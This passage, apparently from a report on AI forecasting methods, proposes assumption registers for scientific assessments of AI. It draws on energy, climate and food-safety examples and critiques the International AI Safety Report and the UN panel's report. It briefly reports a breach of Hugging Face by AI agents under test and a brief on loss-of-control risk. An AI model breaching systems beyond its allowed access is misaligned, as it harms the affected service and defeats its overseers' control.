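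Economic forecasts give a rough idea of how much projections could improve if their assumptions were more accurate. Engelke, Heinisch and Schult (2019) collected forecasts of Germany's economic output from several institutions, along with the assumptions behind them. More than 75% of the squared error in the forecasts was associated with squared errors in the assumptions. Yet eliminating all the assumption errors would have reduced the typical forecast error only from 1.52% to 1.13%, a fall of about 45% in squared terms.

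The gap between 75% and 45% is a reason not to blame every failed forecast on whichever assumption failed with it. For instance, a financial crisis might make an assumption about world trade wrong and also stop German firms from investing for other reasons, so the trade assumption would not have caused the whole error. Even with perfect assumptions, these forecasters would still have had about three-quarters of their typical error.

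### Why listing alternatives produced narrow ranges

The EIA also publishes alternative cases, such as high and low oil prices or fast and slow economic growth, which resemble the low and high values in a register. *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting* (Kaack, Apt and colleagues, 2017) compared these cases with actual values for 18 quantities in outlooks from 2003 to 2014. For each year, it used the range from the lowest to the highest value in any of the EIA's cases. On average, this range contained only 14% of the actual values.

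The EIA had not attached a probability to the ranges, but a reader who took them for the likely limits would have been badly overconfident. A full list of assumptions, each with alternatives, evidently doesn't prevent such overconfidence.

Part of the reason is that the alternative cases vary only a few inputs. Suppose a projection depends on five independent inputs, each of which typically moves the result by 4% in one direction or the other. Their combined effect is typically about 9% (4% times the square root of five), but cases that change one input at a time would typically show only 4%. The cases also leave out any input that nobody thought to vary. Even when the EIA varied the right input, it sometimes underestimated the possible change. In some years, gas production exceeded the case that assumed unusually plentiful supplies and faster technical progress.

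Kaack and colleagues tested a simpler method, which bases the range on the forecaster's past errors. If errors in five-year projections have had a standard deviation of 8%, for example, the 90% range for a new one runs from about 13% below the projection to 13% above it. Ranges built from older outlooks clearly beat the EIA's scenarios when tested on later outlooks.

Forecasters can use this method without knowing why the old projections failed, but it assumes that future projections will be about as accurate as past ones. Kaack and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the model or the energy market could make this assumption false. They also recommend publishing scenarios, because a range based on past errors doesn't show what might cause the next error.

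They also compared the EIA's main projections with a forecast that each quantity would stay at its latest value. This "no change" forecast was more accurate for 10 of the 18 quantities. That was partly luck, because several trends levelled off during the test period, and the forecast would have done badly in a decade of steady growth. But it is a useful baseline for testing any elaborate projection, including one for AI. The equivalent for AI would be to extend the most recent trend without adjustment.

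AI forecasters can't yet use the method based on past errors, at least for the questions people care most about. The method requires many forecasts with known outcomes, all made equally far ahead, and Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasting of artificial general intelligence lacks them. Short-range predictions of test scores would be the easiest to start with, though a range for next year's scores would be a poor guide to the uncertainty about 2035.

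### Scoring climate models twice

Climate scientists have done the most to separate errors in a forecast's inputs from errors in its model. A projection of global temperature combines an assumption about *forcing* (the change that greenhouse gases and other influences make to the Earth's energy balance) with a model of how temperature responds. Modellers can't be expected to know future emissions, which depend on economic growth, technology and politics, so a temperature forecast can be wrong even when the model is good.

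In 2020 Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, scored 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001. They first compared the projected rise in temperature over time with the observed rise. They then compared the amount of warming per unit of forcing, using

implied warming = 3.7 × ΔT / ΔF

where ΔT is the change in temperature, ΔF is the change in forcing due to human activity, and 3.7 watts per square metre is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The result is the warming that a doubling would produce by the time it happened, before the oceans had fully caught up.

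Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model projected warming of 0.3°C per decade based on an assumed rise in forcing of 0.6 units per decade, but forcing actually rose by 0.4 units and temperature by 0.2°C. The projected warming was 50% too high. The whole error came from the assumed forcing, because the projected and actual warming were both 0.5°C per unit of forcing.

As published, 10 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations, meaning that the 95% interval for the difference between them included zero. After the correction, 14 were consistent, because five more projections passed the test and one that had passed before failed.

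The best-known case is the climate model that James Hansen and colleagues published in 1988, which featured prominently in testimony to Congress. Their middle scenario, which they thought the most plausible, projected about 54% more warming than occurred, an error critics have cited as evidence against climate models. Much of the error, though probably not all of it, came from a wrong input. Forcing in the scenario grew 27% faster than it really did, mainly because the modellers expected more methane and halocarbons, a group of industrial gases. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 leaves about 21% too much warming per unit of forcing, which is within the uncertainty of the observations.

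Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is a perfect match and anything below 0 is worse than predicting no change in temperature. The average was 0.69 both before and after the correction, because some scores rose and others fell.

| Projection | Skill as published | Skill after correcting for forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Hansen 1988, high scenario | 0.38 | 0.81 |
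| Hansen 1988, middle scenario | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Hansen 1988, low scenario | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Manabe 1970 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Mitchell 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |

The two 1970 projections did well partly because their errors cancelled out. They assumed the atmosphere responds to forcing at once, ignoring the time it takes to warm the deep ocean, which made their projected temperatures too sensitive to forcing. But they left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too low. A reviewer who investigated only failed forecasts would have missed both mistakes. The same could happen with AI if a forecaster overestimated growth in computing power, underestimated what each increase would achieve, and got the date right.

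The correction assumes that temperature responds roughly linearly to forcing, which is less accurate when forcing changes abruptly. Hansen's low scenario held forcing almost constant after 2000, and Hausfather and colleagues blame this for its poor corrected score. Estimates of past forcing are also uncertain, which widens the margin of error and makes the second test easier to pass. Some of the improvement from 10 to 14 may therefore reflect the wider margin, especially as the average skill score didn't change.

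An AI forecaster could apply the same correction to a time-horizon projection. Suppose she predicts that horizons will grow from 10 hours to 80, assuming that training compute will grow 16-fold. She therefore expects three doublings of the horizon from four doublings of compute. If compute grows only fourfold and the horizon reaches 28 hours, her forecast was far too high. But the horizon doubled about one and a half times while compute doubled twice, which is the ratio she assumed. A reviewer could discover this only if she had published her compute assumption and AI companies had disclosed enough about their training runs to check it.

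### Revisions and errors in AI forecasts

So far, the record of long-range AI forecasts consists mostly of revisions. Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI with as much impact as the industrial revolution, using comparisons such as the computation done by a human brain. It then used assumptions about chip prices, better algorithms and willingness to spend to estimate when developers could afford that much. Her median date was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly because she now thought that AI able to automate programming and AI research would be enough to lead to an impact that large.

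That was a change to an assumption about sufficiency, and readers could see it and disagree with it, as they could with the AI Futures Project's breakdown of its five-year revision. Surveys rarely allow this. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date at which AI researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between surveys held a year apart. The median date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. These medians are reported without the respondents' premises, so readers can't tell which belief changed or whether the respondents shared a reason. But a well-explained revision isn't necessarily an improvement, and 2040 could still turn out to be a worse estimate than 2050.

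Forecasts for a single year can be scored sooner. Ajeya Cotra registered answers to 11 questions on 13 December 2024 and reviewed them a year later. She had overestimated progress on almost every benchmark, or standard test of AI ability. The exception was the original FrontierMath problems, a set of difficult mathematics questions, where the best score jumped from about 2% to about 24% a week after she made her prediction. She also underestimated revenue, predicting that the leading AI companies would be earning about $17 billion a year by December 2025. The organisers' figure was $30.5 billion.

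Cotra noticed that this reversed the usual belief that people underestimate test scores and overestimate practical use. But the direction of her capability errors soon changed. For the end of 2026, she forecast a median longest time horizon of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than roughly 40 hours. GPT-6 Astra may already have reached that level in September. Lowering this forecast because her 2025 capability forecasts were too high would have made it less accurate.

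Because the starting figure was stated, the revenue error can be traced to its sources. The organisers had given a figure of $4.5 billion for 2024, and Cotra multiplied it by about 3.8. A friend later told her that the actual 2024 figure was about $6.4 billion. With the same multiple, she would then have predicted about $24 billion. If her friend was right, a little over half of the $13.5 billion error came from the starting figure, and the rest came from expecting revenue to multiply by 3.8 rather than 4.8.

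She had to reconstruct this from memory. At first she thought she had confused revenue for the whole year with December's revenue multiplied by 12, because the total for 2025 was close to her $17 billion. Then she decided she must have multiplied the starting figure by a growth rate. One line written in a register at the time would have shown how she got her figure. It might not have prevented the error, since the organisers supplied the starting figure and she had little reason to doubt it.

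Eleven answers from one person are too few to establish whether she is overconfident. For 2026, she was about 80% sure that AI would be able to do each of five tasks by the end of the year, such as organising a child's birthday party, so she expects to be right about four of them. If the five are independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would still get three or fewer right about 26% of the time.

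### The comparison nobody has made

None of these records compares forecasts that stated their assumptions with similar ones that did not. Hausfather and colleagues could include a climate projection only if the publication gave future carbon dioxide levels as well as temperatures, because the correction needs both. Engelke and colleagues likewise needed stated assumptions because they measured the errors in them. These studies therefore leave out the forecasts without stated assumptions that could have served as a control group.

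Kaack and colleagues come closest, since they compare two kinds of range around the same projections. But the EIA had published its assumptions for all of them, so the comparison is between ways of expressing uncertainty. The result still separates two benefits that are easy to confuse: knowing how a projection depends on its assumptions and knowing how wrong it might be. The EIA's scenarios showed readers what would follow from a different oil price but were a very poor guide to the projection's likely error. The ranges based on past errors were a much better guide to that error, though they didn't identify any assumptions.

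Forecasters who can trace an error could use what they learn to make later forecasts more accurate. The EIA says it has significantly revised its model's inputs for renewable energy since 2015. A fair test of those revisions would compare errors in outlooks from before and after that year at the same distance ahead, say five years, because newer outlooks have had less time to go wrong and would otherwise look better than they should. It would also allow for how much the cost of solar panels and the tax rules changed in each period.

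## How a scientific assessment of AI could use a register

Governments learn about AI partly from scientific assessments, in which expert panels review the research and summarise it for people who won't read it themselves. The panels revise their reports regularly and already have staff, reviewers and deadlines, so they could maintain a register more easily than a lone forecaster could. They also have a greater need for one, because a sentence in a summary can rest on assumptions from several chapters written by different people.

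### Projections in the International AI Safety Report

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) devotes a section to what AI will be able to do by 2030. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, the second in a series that began after a 2023 summit of world leaders. It openly states the main premise of its projection, which is that the length of software task AI completes 80% of the time keeps doubling every seven months. If that holds, AI systems could do tasks lasting several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. The report adds that many workplaces would need a success rate above 80% before leaving AI unsupervised, and that the test tasks are tidier than real work.

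The report's summaries omit some of these conditions. The key points at the start of the section keep the "if" but leave out the 80% success rate. A list of recent developments near the front of the report describes half-hour tasks as ones AI agents can "reliably complete", although this presumably refers to that same rate.

Other premises can be found only by checking the arithmetic. The key points give a possible 125-fold increase in training compute by 2030, but the main text gives about 3,000-fold if compute keeps growing fivefold a year. Fivefold annual growth multiplies compute by 125 over three years and by 3,125 over five, so the two figures probably differ only because they start from different dates. A reader who sees only one of them cannot know this.

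The figures for training efficiency are harder to reconcile. Bengio and colleagues put the improvement at a factor of two to six a year. They also write that, at the upper end of current estimates, models could need 10 to 100 times less compute for the same ability by 2030. But a sixfold annual improvement compounds to more than 100 times in under three years and about 1,300 times in four. The range of 10 to 100 fits a twofold or threefold annual improvement much better.

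They also expect the largest training runs in 2030 to need 4 to 16 gigawatts of power. They think the United States can probably support runs of about 10 gigawatts, and conclude that a lack of energy is unlikely to stop growth in compute this decade. That conclusion follows only if the runs need no more than about 10 gigawatts, which is the lower half of their range.

None of this overturns their main conclusion that the possible outcomes for 2030 vary widely. But many reviewers apparently missed these problems, perhaps because the figures are pages apart. A register would put each quantity in one row, with one starting date.

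The report illustrates the range of outcomes with four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | What leads there | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Does some tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of help | Returns diminish, compute runs short, investment drops or no breakthrough comes | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
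| Progress slows | A useful assistant that can't robustly learn new skills | Larger training runs bring smaller gains, and investors hold back | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Does many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Compute and data keep growing, and new methods overcome present limits | Moore's law for computer chips |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at mental work | Breakthroughs, with AI doing much more of the research | Cost and speed of DNA sequencing |

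The third column is already a list of premises, and in the first scenario any one of them might be enough. The table lacks a probability for each scenario. Bengio and colleagues call all four plausible and report little agreement among experts about which is most likely.

The scenarios also don't quite match the trend. The key points suggest that, if progress continues at its current rate, AI systems will complete tasks lasting several days by 2030, but the scenario called "Progress continues" has tasks lasting a month. The two figures may assume different success rates. At the end of 2025, the best systems had horizons of about half an hour at 80% success and 2.5 hours at 50%. Doubling every seven months until the start of 2030 would raise these to about seven working days and seven working weeks. The scenario doesn't include a success rate, so this explanation is only a guess.

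The assessment usually says only that "experts disagree" or that some expect one thing and others another, without saying how many hold each view or why. The best exception concerns whether AI progress will soon speed up so much that two years bring as much progress as the six from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave this a median probability of 20%, while superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records, gave it 8%. Estimates rose to 18% on the assumption that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, but the assessment doesn't make clear whose estimates these were.

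The probability of the premise is still missing here. Suppose one forecaster gives 8% overall and 18% if the premise holds. She can't consistently give the premise more than a 44% chance, because 0.18 × 0.44 is already about 8%, but she could give it 40% or 5%. At 40%, she thinks acceleration is very unlikely unless AI gets that good. At 5%, she thinks it would probably come by some other route, if it came at all. An assessment that publishes a conditional probability should also publish the probability of the condition.

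The UK government, which commissioned the series, said an earlier interim report highlighted areas of "uncertainty, consensus or dissent". The 2026 edition covers uncertainty reasonably well, with a good list of evidence gaps that includes how far automation would speed up AI research. Dissent is harder to find, at least in a form that would let a reader decide who is right.

### The UN panel's preliminary report

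The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly established in 2025, published a preliminary report in July. Bengio co-chairs the 40-member panel, so the two assessments are not entirely independent of each other.

The panel bases its main projection on one study's finding that the length of some software tasks AI can do doubles every four to seven months. If this continues, the panel writes, "AI agents will soon complete tasks that currently take human programmers days or weeks." The panel states the condition but gives no date for "soon" and no success rate for "complete." The range of doubling times also matters, because over four years task length would grow about 116-fold if it doubled every seven months and 4,096-fold if it doubled every four.

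The section on trajectories has fewer conditions. The panel describes the field as advancing towards networks of agents and "ultimately, self-improving systems", without stating any conditions. It sorts future developments into short, medium and long term, but gives no dates or probabilities. The long-term list includes exponential acceleration of the technology, which is possible in one of the OECD scenarios and ruled out in two of the others.

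The two assessments also differ over energy. The UN panel writes that a "double shortage" of energy and high-quality data is hampering steady progress, while Bengio and colleagues expect energy probably won't prevent growth in compute before 2030. Both could be true, since a shortage can slow a company without stopping it. But a policymaker who reads both will want to know whether power is a problem, and neither report mentions the other's judgment. If each assessment included a register with a row on electricity, the difference would be obvious.

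The panel's approach leaves little room for disagreement. Its members affirm broad agreement with the findings but don't have to endorse every point. Maria Ressa, the other co-chair, said that the panel required broad scientific consensus before including a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). This rule is sensible for findings about the present but works poorly for premises about the future. If half the members expect current methods to plateau, the panel can't include a finding either way, and readers may take the omission to mean that nobody doubts the trend. The panel's examples of gaps in the evidence cover seven areas, from labour markets to supply chains, but not the future of AI capability.

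The economics section of the same report is much better. The panel shows that forecasts range from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a tenfold rise in output, and attributes much of the difference to assumptions about automation and adoption. It also cites a large survey whose median productivity forecast for 2030 was 1.2% a year, rising to 1.9 or 2.0% if AI advances rapidly. Most of the disagreement was within scenarios, so the experts differed mainly over AI's economic effects, not how fast it would improve. Even this passage would benefit from a register entry, because the main text presents the 1.2% as AI's contribution to productivity while a footnote presents it as total productivity growth.

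The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI took more care in its first thematic brief, on the breach of Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. According to the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief separates what the incident showed from possible future trajectories. It doesn't predict a severe loss of control, and it doesn't treat uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* reported that Bengio, at the launch, distinguished what scientists know from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate" from it, which is where experts still disagree. A register would list the premises that connect what is known to what is extrapolated.

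### Two models from climate science and food safety

Climate scientists have worked on this problem for longer. Authors for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) follow a 2010 guidance note by Mastrandrea and colleagues, which has two scales. *Confidence* runs from very low to very high and depends on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. *Likelihood* assigns probabilities to words, so "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. For each important finding, IPCC authors should also write a *traceable account*, a passage in the full chapter that explains how they arrived at the rating.

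A traceable account contains much of what a register row would, but as prose inside a very long chapter. It is good for a specialist checking one finding, but less useful for noticing that several findings rely on the same premise.

The IPCC makes its long-range projections conditional on scenarios. Its 2021 report gives a best estimate of 2.7°C of warming by the end of the century under a scenario with intermediate emissions, with a very likely (90%) range of 2.1 to 3.5°C. That probability applies only within the scenario, and the IPCC generally gives no probability for the scenario itself.

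Readers don't always respect this. Many people treated one scenario with very high emissions as "business as usual". Hausfather and Peters criticised this in *Nature* in 2020 because such emissions had become increasingly unlikely. Readers could easily make the same mistake with the OECD scenarios for AI, especially "Progress continues", which sounds like a default.

In its 2018 guidance on uncertainty analysis, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union on risks in food, asks its experts to begin with a question precise enough for an observation to settle it, at least in principle. They then work through the data and methods and list what might be wrong with each. Next, they estimate the combined effect of as many of these uncertainties as they can, by calculation or by judgment. They describe any they can't quantify, and make the final probability conditional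 on their assumptions about those.

Like the register for METR's trend, EFSA's method has the advantage of ending with an answer, because assessors must state the combined effect of the uncertainties they list. Its weakness is that this last step relies on expert judgment, and few forecasts about AI have resolved, so it is hard to tell whose judgment is good.

For an AI assessment, EFSA's approach seems better for claims someone can check within a year or two, and the IPCC's for 2030 and beyond, when the result depends on investment and regulation that no panel of scientists can predict. Conditional projections remove much of the uncertainty about climate because physics gives scientists a fairly solid link from emissions to temperature. The link from compute to ability is only an observed pattern, so conditional projections about AI will have wide ranges even when the inputs are fixed.

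### A drafting procedure

The following procedure borrows from both models. It is a proposal, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Step | Who does it |
|---|---|
| 1. Fix the claim | The lead author of the chapter |
| 2. Extract premises | Two readers who did not write the chapter, working separately |
| 3. Compare and merge the lists | A register editor, with both readers |
| 4. Rate support and influence | The chapter's authors and at least two outside reviewers |
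| 5. Record dissent | Whoever disagrees, in their own words |
| 6. Run sensitivity tests | An analyst from outside the writing team |
| 7. Word the summary | The lead writers, with the chair's approval |
| 8. Publish the register | The secretariat, the permanent staff |
| 9. Watch the signposts and reopen rows | A named member of the secretariat |

The UN panel's sentence about days or weeks is a good test case. When the panel published it in July, METR had already estimated one model's horizon at 50% success to be at least 16 hours, or two working days, so by that measure part of the prediction had already come true. At 80% success, where horizons are about a fifth as long, the same model would manage tasks of only about three hours. The lead author has to choose which success rate to use. A reasonable version of the prediction would be that AI agents complete week-long software tasks (40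 hours) 80% of the time on METR's tests.

One of the two readers should know the subject and the other should come from a different field, such as electricity markets. They work from the draft and its main sources, and write down every premise the claim needs. Working separately has a benefit beyond thoroughness, because the overlap between their lists gives a clue to how much both have missed. If one reader finds 12 premises, the other finds 10, and six appear on both lists, the estimated total is

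12 × 10 / 6 = 20

If two readers separately list a projection's premises, the overlap between their lists can be used to estimate how many premises both missed. For example, they might find 16 between them and estimate that about four are missing. Ecologists estimate fish populations in this way, and software engineers have used the method to estimate undiscovered faults. It wrongly assumes that every premise is equally easy to find and that the readers think independently. Both readers will miss premises that everyone takes for granted, so the real number of missing premises is probably higher than the estimate. A small overlap is still a good reason to bring in a third reader.

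The editor then merges duplicates and combines alternative premises into a single row, such as "larger training runs or better algorithms". She shouldn't delete a premise just because it seems obvious, since the ratings in step 4 will show whether it matters.

The IPCC's guidance has good advice for that step. It warns authors that groups tend to converge on one view and become too sure of it, and suggests that each person write down a judgment before discussion starts. The register should show the spread of these first ratings, because an average of "moderate" could mean that everyone thought the evidence moderate, or that half thought it strong and half weak.

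Someone who disagrees with a row should sign a short entry giving their reason and the evidence that would change their mind. A count of votes would be easier to collect but much less useful. Sarma and colleagues argue that decision-makers need to know whether experts differ over facts, models or values, and a dissenter can say which. Each kind of disagreement calls for a different response. More data might settle whether horizons grew more slowly this year, but not how much risk a government should accept.

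The analyst tests sensitivity by changing one assumption at a time. The table starts from a horizon of 3.2 hours at 80% success on 1 April 2026 and shows when the horizon would reach 40 hours.

| Change | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | June 2027 | May 2028 |
| Success rate of 50% instead of 80% | September 2026 | January 2027 |
| Starting value at the low end of METR's interval | October 2027 | November 2028 |
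| Starting value at the high end of METR's interval | November 2026 | May 2027 |
| Horizons for real work 33 times shorter, as Naam calculates for OpenAI | February 2029 | April 2031 |

Changing the doubling time moves the first date by 11 months. Going from tests to real work moves it by 20 months or more, even though the panel's sentence doesn't mention tests. Every row also depends on growth not leveling off.

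The lead writers can now revise the sentence. The panel's original was conditional on the present rate of improvement:

> "AI agents will soon complete tasks that currently take human programmers days or weeks."

A version based on the register might be:

> If the length of the software tasks that AI agents complete 80% of the time on METR's tests keeps doubling every four to seven months, it will reach one working week between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Achieving the same success in ordinary workplaces could take years longer.

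The new sentence is twice as long and less pleasant to read, but readers can check it and see which two things to doubt first. It leaves out the uncertain starting value, which the writers might put in a note. If they need a shorter sentence, they should keep the date, the success rate and the word "tests", and move the rest to the register.

The secretariat publishes the register on the same day as the report, with a version number, a date and a list of changes. Old versions should stay online so that readers can compare the premises with what happened later, as Hausfather and colleagues did for climate models.

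The signpost for this claim can be calculated from doubling times. By 1 April 2027, the 80% horizon should be about 10 hours if it doubles every seven months and about 26 hours if it doubles every four. A best result outside that range would reopen the row on growth, meaning that the raters would review it within, say, a month and publish a new version even if they changed nothing. The person who checks the result should not be one of the authors.

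### Objections and replies

Governments might bargain over the register's rows. A country with a large AI industry could press for a weaker rating on a premise that makes regulation look urgent. A row about who can buy advanced chips would be an obvious target. Tony Oweke represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. His *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a fragile balance between governments, which want assessments that take account of political realities, and scientists, who need freedom from political influence to be credible.

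Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, and in 2014 they removed figures that showed emissions by country income group. The figures remained in the underlying report, which governments accept as a whole without negotiating each line. A register should have the same protection. Governments could comment on any row, and the secretariat would publish the comments, but only the scientists could change a rating.

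Neither AI assessment currently needs line-by-line approval from governments, and the writers of both had full discretion over the content, so the danger is mostly in the future. However, governments can more easily ignore a document they didn't approve. Companies have interests too. The UN panel includes an executive at Google DeepMind, so the register should show the employer of everyone who rates an assumption or dissents.

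A second worry is that a tidy table may make readers overconfident. This is plausible because Hu and Simmons found that filling in a careful-looking form often made people surer of their predictions. But they tested the people who filled in the form, and nobody has shown how reading one affects confidence.

An assessment could test at little cost whether a register makes readers more certain about a projected date. Before publication, the secretariat could give 200 officials the summary, half of them with the register and half without, and ask each for a 90% range for the date in the claim. If the register made the ranges narrower, the authors would know to change its design. Presentation affects how readers interpret uncertainty. Budescu and colleagues found that people took the IPCC's "very likely" to mean a much lower probability than 90%, and that printing the numbers beside the words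 helped. For a register, the best precaution is probably to put the sensitivity results next to the ratings, because readers will find it hard to feel certain about a date if they see it move by three years when an assumption changes.

Confidential data are a harder problem. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI complains that only developers can see fully into their systems, and that government experts mostly receive the test results developers choose to share. This affects some of the most important premises, such as how much AI already speeds up AI research.

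The register can still list the premise. The basis column would say that the evidence is unpublished, who has seen it and what they were allowed to report. A sensible rule would cap the support rating at "weak" if only the company has seen the data, and at "moderate" if an independent person has inspected them in confidence. The analyst should then run the projection with and without the premise, so readers can see how much the projection depends on trust.

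This addresses honesty, but outsiders still won't know the answer. Sarma and colleagues want AI companies to track the automation of their research in a standard format that they could later share. They expect competition and fear of regulation to make companies reluctant to go first, so they suggest an agreement arranged by the industry or with help from governments. Until such an agreement exists, a row marked "unknown outside the companies" is still useful, because governments can use it to see what to ask for.

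Authors may also fill in boxes without thinking, particularly in the last week before a deadline. The contradictory entries in the British sample log show how easily this happens. The main defence is to keep the register short, because a register for every sentence in a report of more than 150 pages would be worthless. Bengio and colleagues open their section on 2030 with five key points, and only two or three of them project what AI will be able to do. Three claims with eight rows each make 24 rows, which a small team can take seriously.

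Allowing blanks would also help. If authors can write "not assessed" under "alternatives", they won't have to invent one, and readers will know that none was assessed. The sensitivity tests are harder to fake than a rating because they require a number that others can recalculate. Before publication, an outsider could also pick three rows at random and ask the authors to defend them. These measures can't force anyone to think, but they make it more likely that careless entries will be noticed.

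Finally, yearly reports lag behind the field. In February, Bengio and colleagues cited a forecast in which experts gave AI a 50% chance of scoring 75% by 2030 on the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics test. By July, the UN panel reported a best score of 88% on a set that also includes harder problems. AI passed the forecast score within about five months of the February report's publication, but the report still includes the forecast.

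Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments will be too slow if the most powerful systems arrive in the late 2020s. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI should have its next annual report ready for an intergovernmental meeting in May 2027, according to the web page for its *Preliminary Report*. The panel can publish briefs in between, and its brief on the Hugging Face breach appeared about ten weeks after the July attack. That is quick for a UN body but slow for a field where some measures double every four months.

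A register is easier to update than a report because a few people can change one row without asking 40 members to agree on new prose. In the FrontierMath case, a signpost such as "best score above 55% before 2027" would have reopened the row within months. The secretariat would then have to decide whether to change the summary too. It should probably add a dated note and leave the original text unchanged, so that officials who quoted the old figure can see what happened to it. This work needs at least one person whose job continues after the report comes out, which is when assessments tend to lose their writers.
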